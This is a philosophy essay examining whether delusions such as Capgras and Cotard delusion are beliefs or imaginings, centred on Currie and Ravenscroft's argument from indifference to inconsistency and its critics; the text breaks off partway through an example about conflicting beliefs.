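# Must Beliefs Answer to Consistency? The Currie and Ravenscroft Argument and Its Critics

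## Belief, imagining and delusion

Delusions are a symptom of several psychiatric and neurological disorders, including schizophrenia, depression and dementia. A person with a delusion is sincerely convinced of something, often something very strange, and stays convinced despite strong evidence against it. Psychiatrists usually classify delusions as beliefs. Some philosophers disagree, partly because the person can seem untroubled when the conviction conflicts with much else they think. In 2002 Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argued that a state is not a belief if the person who has it need not resolve such conflicts, and that delusions are imaginings which patients mistake for beliefs. Whether they were right depends on what belief is and how much consistency it requires.

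The case of one man with dementia shows why the question is hard. He maintained that the woman he lived with was an impostor who looked just like his wife. The philosopher Noordhof recounts in *Delusion and Doxasticism* that the man spoke gently to the supposed impostor and seemed pleased to see her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) cites the same case report when describing patients who are cooperative and even flirtatious with the person they take for a double. But this man also quizzed her about the past, left the house once to look for his real wife, and urged the impostor to come with him to the police station to report the disappearance. Other people with the same conviction behave far less amiably. In *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, Zigic and Aljukic (2025) describe a man of 84 who demanded to see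 his wife's identity card and then broke down the door of the bathroom where she had hidden from him.

The first man's words and his search suggest that he believed his wife was gone. But his contentment in the impostor's company suggests something less than belief, unless a person can believe something and still react in ways that don't fit it.

### Believing and imagining

To believe something is to take it to be true, in a way that normally guides reasoning and action. The dispute is over what else belief requires. To imagine something, in the sense used here, is to entertain it without taking it to be true. The two states differ in their causes, their effects on behaviour, and their relation to the person's other beliefs.

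Beliefs typically come from perception, memory, inference and what other people say, and they typically change when the evidence changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts this link to evidence among the few features of belief on which most researchers agree. Imaginings respond to facts differently. Noordhof gives the example of a child who pretends that her father has magic powers and may insist that he hold the wooden stick that serves as his wand. Her imagining does respond to some facts, but Noordhof points out that it does so only within the game. Her belief that he is walking towards her responds to his approach whether she is playing or not.

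The other feature of belief on which most researchers agree is that it combines with desire to produce action. Someone who wants tea and believes that the kettle is in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Imagining can sometimes produce behaviour in the same way. The philosopher David Velleman described children who pretend to be elephants, imagine that they have sucked water up their trunks, and blow to spray one another. Noordhof replies that imagining stops driving behaviour outside the game while beliefs continue to do so, and that most beliefs continue to operate during the game too. For example, children who pretend that a lump of playdough is a pie are surprised if somebody actually tries to eat it. He concludes that belief is the least context-sensitive of the states that produce action in this way, though he does not require a belief to operate in every context.

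High stakes are one context in which a belief may fail to operate. If a man believes a gun is unloaded and someone offers him £5 to point it at his head and pull the trigger, he will probably refuse, and he can sensibly do so even if he is very confident that it is unloaded. If his credence (his degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1) that the gun is unloaded is *c*, and he values his life at *L* pounds, the offer is worth taking only if 5*c* is greater than (1 − *c*)*L*. With an illustrative credence of 0.999 and a life valued at a million pounds, his expected gain is about £5 and his expected loss is £1,000. Noordhof leaves open whether the man keeps his belief and the stakes excuse his not acting on it, or whether the stakes unsettle the belief itself, but on either reading he was not merely imagining that the gun was unloaded.

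Currie and Ravenscroft based their argument on the remaining contrast, which concerns contrary beliefs. Someone who believes that the chemist's is open and then learns that it closed an hour ago makes a mistake if he goes on believing both. But if he imagines that the chemist's is open, perhaps while planning a story, he can know that it is shut and nobody would think him at fault.

### Capgras and Cotard delusion

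Capgras delusion is the conviction that an impostor has replaced a familiar person. It is named after the French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras, who in 1923 reported on a woman who complained that doubles had replaced her husband and other people she knew. The person supposedly replaced is usually a spouse or close relative, but Coltheart and Davies, in *What is Capgras delusion?*, consider similar convictions about acquaintances, familiar voices, pets and personal possessions. The clinical paper *Beyond the Imposter* associates the condition most often with schizophrenia, delusional disorder and schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of schizophrenia with those of a mood disorder. It also occurs in dementia and after head injuries.

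A common explanation of Capgras delusion is that it starts from a loss of feeling. Familiar faces normally produce a small bodily response, which is reduced in these patients. A patient can see that the face looks just like his wife's, yet it does not feel like hers, and the thought of an impostor would account for the mismatch. Researchers disagree about whether this odd experience is enough to produce the delusion. Some people seem to have the same kind of brain damage, and presumably the same experience, without drawing the same conclusion. Many theorists therefore posit a second fault in how patients assess the thought.

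In Cotard delusion the patient is convinced that she is dead, that she does not exist, or that she has lost her organs or her blood. The French neurologist Jules Cotard described it in 1880 as a delusion of negation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the patient may lose feeling towards all her surroundings, rather than only towards particular people as in Capgras delusion, or she may feel unreal or detached from herself.

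Both conditions are usually monothematic, meaning that the patient has a single delusion or a few delusions on one theme. In *Delusional belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay (2011) contrast monothematic delusions with polythematic ones, which range over many topics. A person who thinks that aliens are taking over human bodies, controlling her movements and sending her messages through the television has polythematic delusions. Monothematic delusions can appear in people whose other beliefs are "entirely unremarkable" (Coltheart, Langdon and McKay 2007, *Schizophrenia and Monothematic Delusions*).

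The number of themes in a delusion is distinct from how much the delusion affects the rest of a person's thinking. A man may say that an impostor has replaced his wife, draw no further conclusions, and show no concern for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a delusion like his circumscribed. If he reasoned that the impostor must have come to harm him, his delusion would be elaborated, though it would still have only one theme. Monothematic delusions tend to be circumscribed and polythematic ones elaborated, with exceptions in both directions. That tendency explains why philosophers argue so much about Capgras and Cotard delusion and rather little about the more common delusions of persecution. They doubt that a person believes a delusion when it seems unconnected to everything else the person thinks and does, but someone who rearranges his life to escape his enemies gives little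 reason to doubt that he believes in them.

### Four kinds of conflict

"Sitting apart" can mean several things, and the literature often runs them together. Four need separating:

| Conflict | What clashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inconsistency | Two contents, one of which denies the other | "This woman is my wife" and "This woman is not my wife" |
| Indirect inconsistency | Contents that cannot all be true, though it takes an inference to see it | "This woman first met me last month" and "This woman danced with me twenty years ago" |
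| Conflict with evidence | A content and the evidence available to the person | Her identity card is in order, and he still says that she is a stranger |
| Conflict with conduct | A content and what the person does | He says that his wife is missing and makes no attempt to find her |

A person's beliefs can conflict with the evidence and still be consistent with each other. A man who thinks the identity card is a forgery may have consistent beliefs, however bad his reasons for them. He becomes inconsistent only if he accepts that the card is genuine and proves who she is, but still calls her an impostor.

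A person's actions are even harder to interpret, because they depend on desires as well as beliefs. A husband who does not search for his missing wife may not believe that she is missing, but he may also not want her back, or be too ill to want much at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome suggest that some patients do believe their delusions but fail to acquire or keep the motivation to act on them, which would fit the loss of drive common in schizophrenia.

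In *What are delusions?*, a review of the whole debate, López-Silva, Núñez de Prado-Gordillo and Fernández-Castro draw a similar distinction between bad integration, in which attitudes clash with one another, and double bookkeeping, in which attitudes clash with behaviour. Currie and Ravenscroft's argument from inconsistency concerns bad integration. A patient who ignores evidence, or who is pleasant to the supposed impostor, may also give grounds for doubting that he believes what he says, but those grounds need separate arguments.

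The distinction between direct and indirect inconsistency also matters. Noordhof thinks that delusions rarely contradict a patient's other beliefs directly, and that more often the patient has beliefs that other people judge to conflict with the delusion. If so, some patients who appear indifferent to a contradiction may not have noticed one. Believers often fail to notice such conflicts, though it would be much stranger for them to notice one and not care.

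### What a state does and what it ought to do

The American Psychiatric Association's current diagnostic manual describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", but whether delusions are beliefs is the point at issue. A more neutral description would be a clinically significant conviction that a person holds against strong contrary evidence, whether or not the conviction is a belief. A delusion need not be false, since a man may have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful, based on absurd signs, and happen to be right.

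The doxastic view holds that delusions are beliefs, and the anti-doxastic view denies this. The doxastic view is dominant, and it is supported by the fact that patients report their delusions with conviction and, when asked whether they really believe them, generally insist that they do. These reports do not settle the question, because patients who mistook their imaginings for beliefs, as Currie proposed, would insist just as sincerely. Many who deny that delusions are essentially beliefs allow that some patients do believe the content of their delusions, and some defenders of the doxastic view allow that other patients have a different kind of state.

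Much of the disagreement comes from two different ways of defining belief. One is by its functional role, which is what typically causes a mental state and what that state typically causes in turn. López-Silva and colleagues give the example of believing that the cat is hungry. Hearing the cat miaow near its feeder causes the belief, which leads the person to conclude that nobody has fed the cat for a while and to look for cat food. On a functional theory, a state is a belief if it has this general kind of role. The functionalist argument against the doxastic view is that many delusions lack such a role, since they leave the patient's other thoughts and behaviour largely unchanged.

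The other way is to ask what a belief ought to do. People commonly hold beliefs to several norms, or standards. A belief should rest on adequate evidence, fit with the person's other beliefs, and show in what he does. Interpretivists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett use such standards to settle who believes what. On their view, to interpret someone is to find the beliefs and desires that make his behaviour as reasonable as possible, and if too little of it can be made reasonable, talk of belief no longer applies. The case against the doxastic view on this approach is that patients with delusions fall too far short of the standards.

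On a functional theory, if a state never has the effects of belief in ordinary circumstances, that is a reason to think it is not a belief. On a normative theory, a state that breaks a norm is naturally seen as a bad belief, just as a broken promise is still a promise. To use the norm to show that the state is not a belief, one must also argue that falling short of the norm, or falling far enough short, disqualifies it. Functional theories have a complication too, because a functional role concerns what typically happens, and a belief can lack its usual effects when something interferes. A patient who fears that the hospital will detain him may keep quiet about the impostor and treat her politely. Noordhof, who defends a functional theory, thinks Eric Schwitzgebel overlooks this possibility when he requires a belief actually to play its role in the person who has it. Noordhof argues that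 someone who is always in unusual circumstances might have a belief that never behaves as beliefs normally do. This is coherent, but it makes the claim that a patient believes his delusion rather hard to test.

### What hangs on the answer

The classification of delusions affects what researchers need to investigate. If Capgras delusion is a belief, they need to explain how people form and revise beliefs and how that process goes wrong. If it is an imagining, they would start with how imagination works and how people normally recognize that they are only imagining. The classification may also affect treatment. López-Silva and colleagues observe that discussing the arguments for and against a delusion could make sense if the patient believes it, but would make little sense if delusions were more like perceptual illusions, which generally persist even after people understand them.

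Whether a delusion is a belief or an imagining also affects how other people may criticise a patient. Telling someone that he contradicts himself is a fair complaint if he believes both things, but not if he is imagining one of them. The legal and ethical questions are more serious. Bortolotti has argued that people are readier to regard someone as autonomous and responsible when they can understand his behaviour through ordinary beliefs and desires, so the classification may affect whether doctors accept a patient's consent to treatment or his refusal of it. It does not settle such questions alone, since a person can believe something and still be unable to make a sound decision about it.

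The answer matters for animals and robots as well as for psychiatric patients. Noordhof considers a proposal on which a modest standard of rationality determines what counts as a believer of any kind, and psychology then discovers what belief is like in humans, other higher mammals or robots. He would rather build the modest standard into the functional role of belief itself. Either way, a strict requirement to notice and resolve contradictions would leave fewer believers, since a creature can act on how it takes things to be without ever checking one belief against another.

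## The argument that indifference to inconsistency rules out belief

The argument rests on one sentence in *Recreative Minds*, Currie and Ravenscroft's 2002 book on imagination. They consider someone who claims to have discovered a peculiar kind of belief that brings "no obligation to resolve or even to be concerned about inconsistencies" with beliefs of other kinds. They write that the right response is that "he is talking about something other than belief". Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, quotes the whole sentence and gives its page as 176.

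The sentence is about what a person is obliged to do, not what anyone in fact does. It also covers only conflicts between the peculiar states and ordinary beliefs, so the peculiar states might still have to be consistent with one another. Imaginings seem to work like this. A novelist makes a mistake if she gives a character two different birthdays, but not if she gives London a street she knows it lacks.

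Currie had other reasons for first thinking of delusions as imaginings. In *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations* (2000), he began with the psychologist Chris Frith's theory that people with schizophrenia lose the sense that they are the agents of their own actions and thoughts. Currie suggested that such people might mistake some of their imaginings for perceptions and others for beliefs. Porcher reports that Currie also thought a delusion absorbs a patient's mental resources without engaging his behaviour as a belief would. The psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler had noted this in 1916, writing that patients who claim to be dogs rarely bark.

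Inconsistency entered the argument a year later, when Currie and Jureidini (2001), in *Delusion, rationality, empathy*, commented on a paper about monothematic delusions. They wrote that imaginings naturally coexist with the beliefs they contradict and "leave their possessors unwilling to resolve the inconsistency" (quoted in Wilkinson 2013, *Beyond Believing Badly*). "Unwilling" describes a patient's psychology, but by 2002 the word was "obligation". Much of the trouble with the argument comes from this change, since a person can be unwilling to do what he has an obligation to do.

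### The argument in steps

The sentence from *Recreative Minds* states a condition on belief. To apply it to delusions, one has to add an observation about patients. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie put the observation clearly in 2005, in a paper that defends the doxastic view against Currie. In the passage that Porcher quotes, they describe the opposing case as resting on the fact that deluded patients often "show little interest in resolving apparent contradictions" between the delusion and their other beliefs. The argument then runs:

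1. If a state is a belief, the person who has it has an obligation to resolve inconsistencies between it and his other beliefs, or at least to be concerned about them.
2. A patient with a delusion is not concerned about inconsistencies between the delusion and his beliefs.
3. If he is not concerned about them, he has no obligation to resolve them or to be concerned about them.
4. So he has no such obligation with regard to his delusion.
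5. So his delusion is not a belief.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the third step, which appears in neither the sentence from the book nor the clinical observation.

Perhaps we could avoid the third step by describing the patient differently. "Indifferent to inconsistency" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own matching claim about belief. The last row of the table uses the consistency norm, which requires people not to hold inconsistent beliefs, or to resolve the conflict when they notice it.

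| Claim about the delusion | Claim about belief that would make the argument valid | Could observing patients support the claim about the delusion? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient never revises it to remove a conflict | People revise every conflicting belief sooner or later | Yes, given long enough |
| The patient cannot revise it | Anyone who has a belief is able to revise it | Only indirectly |
| The patient does not care about the conflict | Nobody is indifferent to a conflict among his beliefs | Yes |
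| No consistency norm applies to it | A consistency norm applies to every belief | Not by itself |

Only the claim that no consistency norm applies fits Currie and Ravenscroft's condition. With that claim the argument is valid as it stands, but it is also the claim that clinicians are least able to check. They can see whether a patient changes his mind, and can often tell whether a contradiction troubles him, but they cannot see whether a norm applies to him.

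The other claims are easier to support than the matching claims about belief, which are weak. People do not revise every belief that conflicts with another. A man may believe that his aunt was born in 1950 and that she turned twenty in 1968, and keep both beliefs until he dies because he never considers them together.

According to Noordhof's *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, the philosopher Carolina Flores holds that a believer needs only the capacity to respond rationally to evidence for and against what he believes. Flores thinks that patients have this capacity with regard to their delusions, but that masking factors, such as strange experiences or strong motives, stop it from showing. She points out that patients often give up their delusions during cognitive behaviour therapy, which they could not do without this capacity.

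Noordhof is not persuaded. If a sports injury forces someone to stop before he has run two miles, he cannot at present run two miles, and it would be odd to say that the injury only masks his ability. A success does not always show a capacity either, since a person who hits the bullseye once by luck may be unable to do it reliably. Noordhof concludes that patients with monothematic delusions probably lack the capacity to respond rationally to evidence against the delusion, even though they can respond rationally to evidence in general. He thinks that this significantly supports the anti-doxastic view.

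Indifference to inconsistency rules out belief only if beliefs must in fact be responsive to evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton distinguishes this claim from the claim that beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence. She observes that the first claim has many supporters, but that they rarely argue for it and instead present it as an obvious conceptual truth. One of Noordhof's own examples makes it look less obvious. He imagines a parent who cannot accept strong evidence that her son committed a terrible crime, and says she is incapable of responding to it rationally. Yet he also says she believes her son is innocent, which is surely the natural description.

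Clinical observation best supports the remaining claim, that patients do not care. But Bayne and Pacherie say only that this is "often" so, and a patient who seems not to care about a conflict may have missed it. The matching claim about belief also needs qualifying, because people live comfortably with conflicts they seldom think about. Bortolotti, in a remark Porcher quotes, says most philosophers find it hard to accept that a believer could have conflicting attitudes both active "at the forefront of their minds". To use this against the doxastic view, one would need a patient who has the delusion and the contrary belief in mind together, agrees that they conflict, and doesn't mind.

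### From not caring to having no obligation

As a general principle, the third step is false. A debtor who throws away every letter from the bank still owes the money, and most people would think worse of him for his indifference. If indifference cancelled the obligation to be consistent, only people who cared about consistency could fail to meet that obligation, and anyone could escape it by ceasing to care.

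Wilkinson makes a related point with chess. A player who leaves her queen to be taken for nothing has made a bad move, because she has violated an evaluative norm, which separates good play from bad. If she moves her bishop like a rook, she violates a constitutive norm, which settles what counts as playing, and so has not made a chess move at all. Anti-doxasticists take a patient's failings to be like the illegal bishop move. Wilkinson thinks that forming a conviction without good evidence, and keeping it despite contrary evidence, are more like losing the queen. In his view, it is part of the nature of belief that a believer *ought* to aim at truth, but not that she does, so someone who sifts the evidence in a biased way still believes, though badly.

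The same reasoning applies to consistency. If every belief brings an obligation to be consistent, a patient who believes his delusion and is indifferent to a contradiction neglects an obligation that he has *because* he believes it.

However, the comparison with debt assumes that there was a loan. Two men may ignore the same letters from a bank, one because he is feckless and the other because he never borrowed anything, and only the first owes money. Similarly, a man who believes that his wife is an impostor and a man who only imagines it might be equally unconcerned by the evidence of her identity card. A defender of Currie and Ravenscroft needs to explain what makes a state a belief, as borrowing makes someone a debtor.

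The best candidate is the way a person regulates the state. When someone believes a thing, conflicts between it and his other beliefs tend to catch his attention, to bother him, and to end with a change on one side or the other. He may do all this badly, and then other people can rightly accuse him of being inconsistent. But if nothing in him even tends to keep a state in line with his beliefs, there seems no more reason to apply the consistency norm to it than to a daydream. A bishop that stands on a mantelpiece as an ornament breaks no rule of chess, wherever its owner puts it. On this proposal two claims replace the third step:

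- A consistency norm applies to a state only if the person has some tendency to keep it consistent with his beliefs.
- The patient has no such tendency with regard to his delusion.

The argument is again valid, and the comparison with the debtor no longer refutes it. The philosopher Philip Gerrans has suggested a mechanism for something like it. According to Neil Levy's *Imagination and delusion*, Gerrans proposes that a region at the front of the brain tests genuine beliefs for consistency. Delusions, on this proposal, come from the default network, a group of brain regions active when people think about themselves, and the patient fails to test them. In a reply to Levy, Gerrans says he would happily restrict belief to whatever a person can test in this way. He accepts that much of what passes for belief would then turn out to be imagination that people act on, and gives the example of university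 administrators who imagine themselves to be competent.

The weak point is now the claim that patients have no tendency to keep their delusions consistent with their beliefs. Patients' unconcern about inconsistency does not establish this, because a tendency can be weak or blocked. Noordhof notes that functionalists such as Brian Loar allow for this. On Loar's theory, someone who believes a thing does not also believe its opposite, but he meant this to hold in general, with exceptions. Flores points to signs that patients do have the tendency. They try to explain away the evidence against their delusions, and they avoid encountering more of it. A husband who says that the impostor must have forged the identity card has removed a conflict between his delusion and something else he believes. He would not need to do that for a story he was merely imagining. Noordhof denies that such behaviour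 shows an ability to respond to the evidence *rationally*, but he grants that these patients can respond to it in some way, and the repaired argument fails if they do. It might still succeed for patients who offer no explanations at all, which would support the weaker view that some delusions are not beliefs.

Wilkinson would object to making regulation a requirement. If a mad scientist implanted a conviction in someone's brain, the victim would have acquired it without regard to evidence, but it would still count as a belief if he acted on it in the right way. The same goes for the convictions of extremist cult members. Wilkinson therefore separates "upstream" matters, which concern how a state arises and whether evidence can shift it, from "downstream" ones, which concern what the person goes on to think, feel and do because of it. He holds that only downstream failures count against a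 state being a belief.

Inconsistency can involve either an upstream or a downstream failure. Suppose a man notices that his delusion conflicts with his belief that nobody entered the house last night. He could give up the delusion, or he could decide that somebody got in after all. If he fails to give up the delusion, that is an upstream failure, and on Wilkinson's view it shows only that he is stubborn. If the delusion never leads him to change anything else he thinks, that is a downstream failure and a real reason to doubt that he believes it. So when a patient is indifferent to inconsistency, the evidence against belief is that the delusion has so little effect on his other beliefs.

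Wilkinson concludes that one could still deny that delusions are beliefs on the ground that they lack the downstream effects of beliefs, since people with Capgras delusion "never worry" about the person who has supposedly gone missing. "Never" is too strong, because the man with dementia whose case Noordhof recounts went out to look for his wife. Wilkinson also mentions a figure of 18 per cent for Capgras cases in which the patient is violent towards the supposed impostor.

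Even if the repair works, it makes the norm unnecessary. If a tendency towards consistency decides whether the norm applies, one can argue directly that beliefs involve such a tendency and delusions do not. This is a version of what Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014), in *The Causal Role Argument*, call the argument from causal role. They regard it as the main argument against the doxastic view and judge it to be "at best, wanting". Currie and Ravenscroft's sentence seemed to offer something firmer, a truth about belief that anyone could recognise without studying patients, but the repaired argument depends on how particular patients' minds work.

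### Imaginings mistaken for beliefs

Currie and his collaborators also offer a metacognitive account of what delusions are, if not beliefs (metacognition is thinking about one's own mental states). On this account, a husband with Capgras delusion *imagines* that an impostor has replaced his wife, and has the false second-order belief that he believes it. He may well still believe that the woman in the kitchen is his wife.

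The account is meant to explain both why the husband speaks sincerely and why he can keep the delusion alongside contrary beliefs. Noordhof says that imaginings and contrary beliefs ordinarily coexist without putting pressure on each other. A person absorbed in a story, for example, puts his contrary beliefs into the background, where they remain available for when the story ends.

Currie draws on Frith's idea about agency to explain how anyone could make such a mistake. Imagining is something people do, and they normally have some sense of doing it. The patient, in Currie's words as Noordhof quotes them, "fails to monitor the self-generatedness of her imagining", so the thought seems to come to her from the world, as a belief based on experience would.

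The process may begin with an odd experience, such as seeing a familiar face without the usual feeling of familiarity. *Mood, Delusions and Poetry*, an essay that compares delusions with poetic imagination, quotes Currie and Jureidini's remark that imagining is "much more easily triggered by perception than is belief". They add that people quite commonly imagine wild hypotheses when something odd happens. So a healthy man whose wife suddenly looked strange to him might also briefly imagine that she was a double, but he would recognise the thought as his own invention and drop it, whereas the patient would not. One attraction of the account is that it treats the first appearance of the bizarre idea as fairly ordinary and places the fault in what happens next.

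### Objections to the metacognitive account

Wilkinson thinks the comparison between belief and imagining is confused. Belief seems to be a standing disposition, which a person has even when thinking about something else, while imagining is an episode that begins and ends. Currie could reply that a patient has a standing disposition to imagine the same thing repeatedly. But it is not obvious what would keep the disposition going. As Noordhof observes in another context, patients with Capgras delusion have the strange experience only when they see the person in question, so they do not have it for large parts of the day or when a psychiatrist is interviewing them.

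A more serious worry is that the false belief about oneself would turn the imagining into a belief. Currie himself saw that someone who believes that he believes his wife has gone missing will assume that she has, and so is likely to end up believing it. Noordhof thinks the connection is tighter still, because believing that one believes something already brings much of what the belief itself would bring. A man who thinks he believes his wife has gone missing ought to worry about her, and ought to be puzzled if he finds that he doesn't.

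Levy adds evidence that imaginings readily become beliefs in healthy people. Guides to "channelling" aliens or spirits tell beginners to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves, and Levy infers that some channellers start by pretending and end up believing. He also describes a father who at first denied abusing his daughters, then tried on his pastor's advice to recover the memories by imagining, and eventually confessed even to satanic rituals. Levy finds no difference in functional role between this man's professed beliefs and real ones.

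Currie has a partial answer. Thinking that one believes something cannot guarantee that one does, or self-deception would be impossible, and Levy accepts that self-deception is at least an apparent exception. Wilkinson's example of a boss who claims to believe in the equality of the sexes but whose hiring is plainly sexist might be another. Currie still needs to explain why patients in particular would think they believe something without believing it.

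Gerrans argues that a prominent delusion takes up so much of the patient's attention that he never properly tests it, and so neither accepts nor rejects it. Levy replies that this makes patients in one respect *more* rational than other people, who tend to slide into believing what they imagine. He also points to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which intrusive thoughts are at least as absorbing, yet most people who have them recognise that they are unreasonable. Gerrans answers that they recognise this at other times but not when something sets off the obsession. Levy would then expect their insight to vanish whenever their symptoms appear, and he says he has seen no evidence of this, though he does not claim to know the research well. Currie could also concede that some patients began by imagining their delusions and came to believe them, but the account would then no longer cover all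 the cases it was meant to cover.

Noordhof's objection about contradiction does the most damage to the argument from inconsistency. Let *p* be the proposition that an impostor has replaced the patient's wife. According to the metacognitive account, the patient's attitudes are as follows:

- He imagines *p*.
- He believes not-*p*.
- He believes that he believes *p*.
- If he is aware of his ordinary belief about his wife, he also believes that he believes not-*p*.

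An outside observer who accepted the account would find no inconsistency between the patient's imagining and his belief. But the patient does not know that he is imagining. As far as he can tell, he holds two contradictory beliefs, and it is hard to see why that should bother him any less than if he really held both. Currie and his colleagues introduced imagining to explain the patient's unconcern, but it cannot explain this if the patient takes his imagining for a belief.

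Perhaps the patient tries to resolve the contradiction but fails because reasons do not shift an imagining. But then we would expect him to be frustrated, and the account was supposed to explain his indifference. Or perhaps something distracts him from the contradiction. But as Noordhof points out, distraction would equally explain how a patient could go on *believing* both things, so a defender of the doxastic view can use the same explanation without mentioning imagination.

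Bayne and Pacherie raise a different problem, about why the mistake is so selective. If a patient cannot tell his imaginings from his beliefs, he should make the error generally, and sometimes believe that he believes the plot of a film. But someone with a monothematic delusion makes it about only one theme. Currie could answer that only certain imaginings lack the usual signs of being the patient's own work, perhaps because a vivid and repeated experience prompts them. That would fit Capgras delusion reasonably well, since the experience there concerns a few familiar faces. It fits less well with the theory that Currie started from, because a general loss of the sense of agency should affect much more than one thought. If the loss is confined to one thought, Currie needs to explain why, just as two-factor theorists need to explain why a fault in assessing evidence shows up on a single theme.

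Patients also seem to hold the false belief "I believe this" as firmly as the delusion itself, since they go on insisting that they mean what they say. If a belief must give way to strong contrary evidence, this may not be a belief either, and the account would lose the mistaken belief it relies on. If a belief need not give way, the stubbornness of a delusion is no reason to deny that the patient believes it. Currie could reply that patients seldom meet strong evidence against "I believe this". Relatives and doctors tell the husband that the woman is his wife, but hardly anyone tells him that he doesn't really believe she is someone else.

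Still, the husband can get some evidence about what he believes without anyone's help. Wilkinson cites the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Asked whether he believes that Paris is the capital of France, a person thinks about France rather than examining his own mind. If the husband did the same, he would ask whether an impostor had replaced his wife. If he answers yes, it is hard to deny that he believes it. If he answers no, because he still believes that she is his wife, he learns that he does not hold the belief he claims to hold. So Currie has to suppose that the husband judges his own state of mind in some other way, perhaps by how the thought seems to arrive, and never corrects the result by the ordinary method.

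That makes his belief about himself look resistant to evidence after all, but it does not make that belief inconsistent with anything else he believes. "She is my wife" and "I believe that she is not my wife" can both be true, although it would be odd for a man to say them together.

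## Whether belief as such requires consistency

Currie and Ravenscroft thought it obvious that belief carries an obligation to be concerned about inconsistency. Most philosophers agree that belief has some connection with consistency, but they disagree about how strong the connection is and whether it applies to each belief separately or to a person's beliefs taken together.

### Interpretation and minimal rationality

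Donald Davidson thought that believers must be largely consistent because otherwise nobody could work out what they believed. Suppose an interpreter meets a stranger whose language she does not know, with only his sounds and movements to go on. She has to assume that most of what he thinks is true and fits together, or she would have no reason to prefer one interpretation over another. Davidson also held that a belief gets its content partly from the person's other beliefs. A man who says that an impostor has replaced his wife must also believe that a wife is a person, that an impostor pretends to be someone else, and so on. If he denied all of this, we would not know what he was saying about her.

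Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion by thinking about prediction. On his view, to treat someone as a believer is to work out what he ought to believe and want in his situation, and to expect him to act accordingly. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and gives 11 cents in change instead of 13. Perhaps the boy believes that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand come to 13 cents, or that the lemonade costs 14. Each of these beliefs implies further mistakes that he may never make, and Dennett thought there might be no correct answer to the question of what the boy believes.

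These arguments support a requirement on a person's beliefs as a whole. A patient with a single delusion has countless other beliefs that fit together well enough for an interpreter to work with. Davidson also allowed for local failures. He thought a person could believe something and also believe its opposite, but could not put the two together and believe the resulting contradiction. So interpretationism (the view that Davidson and Dennett share) rules out wholesale inconsistency, but it does not show that every belief must answer to the others, as Currie and Ravenscroft need it to.

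Even a requirement that applies to a person's beliefs as a whole has to be modest, because nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak considered the simplest method, listing every combination of truth and falsehood and looking for one that makes all the beliefs true. With *n* independent propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had been running since the beginning of the universe, it would by now have got through only about 138 propositions, which have roughly 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. Quicker methods exist for many sets of propositions, but no known method is quick for all of them.

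Cherniak therefore asked much less of believers. He required only that, if inconsistencies arose among their beliefs, they would *sometimes* eliminate *some* of them. A man who corrects himself about train times and the price of milk meets this condition, even if he never resolves a conflict that involves his delusion. The condition helps us decide who counts as a believer, but we cannot use it to determine which of that person's states are beliefs.

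A condition on individual states has to be more specific. Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, proposes that a state is a belief only if the person who has it would feel some discomfort on noticing that it clashed with their other attitudes, and would take steps to restore coherence. These steps can happen automatically and need not be rational, so making up an excuse is enough. Ganapini draws on psychological research into this kind of discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance. In one experiment, children thought less of a toy after being told that they could not play with it.

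Imaginings do not produce this reaction. Ganapini describes a director making two films at once who imagines something different on each set. She knows which imagining belongs to which film and feels no pressure to reconcile them. Whether a person feels such pressure seems a good test for telling belief from imagining. It is close to the repaired version of Currie and Ravenscroft's argument, which required a believer to have some tendency to keep a state in line with his other beliefs. But Ganapini thinks that many delusions pass this test for belief, because patients invent explanations when challenged.

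### Norms of truth and norms of consistency

The requirement discussed so far concerns what believers tend to do, but Currie and Ravenscroft wrote about obligation. Bayne (2010), in *Delusions as Doxastic States*, describes where such an obligation might come from. To believe that there are penguins is to commit oneself to the truth of that claim. On Bayne's account, two sets of norms apply to someone with such a commitment. Long-arm norms govern the relation between a belief and the world, and the main one is probably truth. Short-arm norms govern the belief's relation to the person's other mental states, and they probably include consistency.

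Someone who imagines on a whim that he is Napoleon has not failed at anything, although what he imagines is false. (Some imagining can succeed or fail, as when a person pictures a sofa in a room to see if it would fit, but Bayne sets this kind aside because delusions look more like whims.) Imagination does have to be consistent within a single episode. A person who imagines being on a lake in Peru cannot also imagine being in a cellar in Paris at that moment, though he is free to imagine the cellar tomorrow. Beliefs have to be consistent across episodes too, because they are all about one world. What a person believes in the classroom has to fit with what he believes at home, which is why Bayne doubts that anyone can properly keep beliefs in separate compartments.

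Bayne's account explains why Currie and Ravenscroft's sentence sounds right. They described supposed beliefs that could conflict freely with beliefs of other kinds, much as an episode of imagining can conflict with everything outside it. If the demand for consistency applies across all beliefs, such states are not beliefs.

However, on this account anyone who makes the commitment is subject to the norm, whether or not they care about it. Bayne gives the example of a philosopher who maintains that nobody knows anything and then says she knows where her car keys are. Unless she can reconcile these claims, others can fairly accuse her of inconsistency. Before criticising a patient in the same way, we have to find out whether he has made such a commitment. Bayne doubts that there is one answer for all delusions. He thinks that some involve commitment, that others may be "a kind of imaginative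 charade", and that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter.

It is also easy to exaggerate what the commitment involves. Williams, in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*, imagines Beth, who insists that the butler is innocent of murder but believes four other things that together imply his guilt:

- The murderer was in the toolshed at midnight.
- The murderer was one of the staff.
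- The person in the shed was over six feet tall.
- The butler is the only member of staff over six feet tall.

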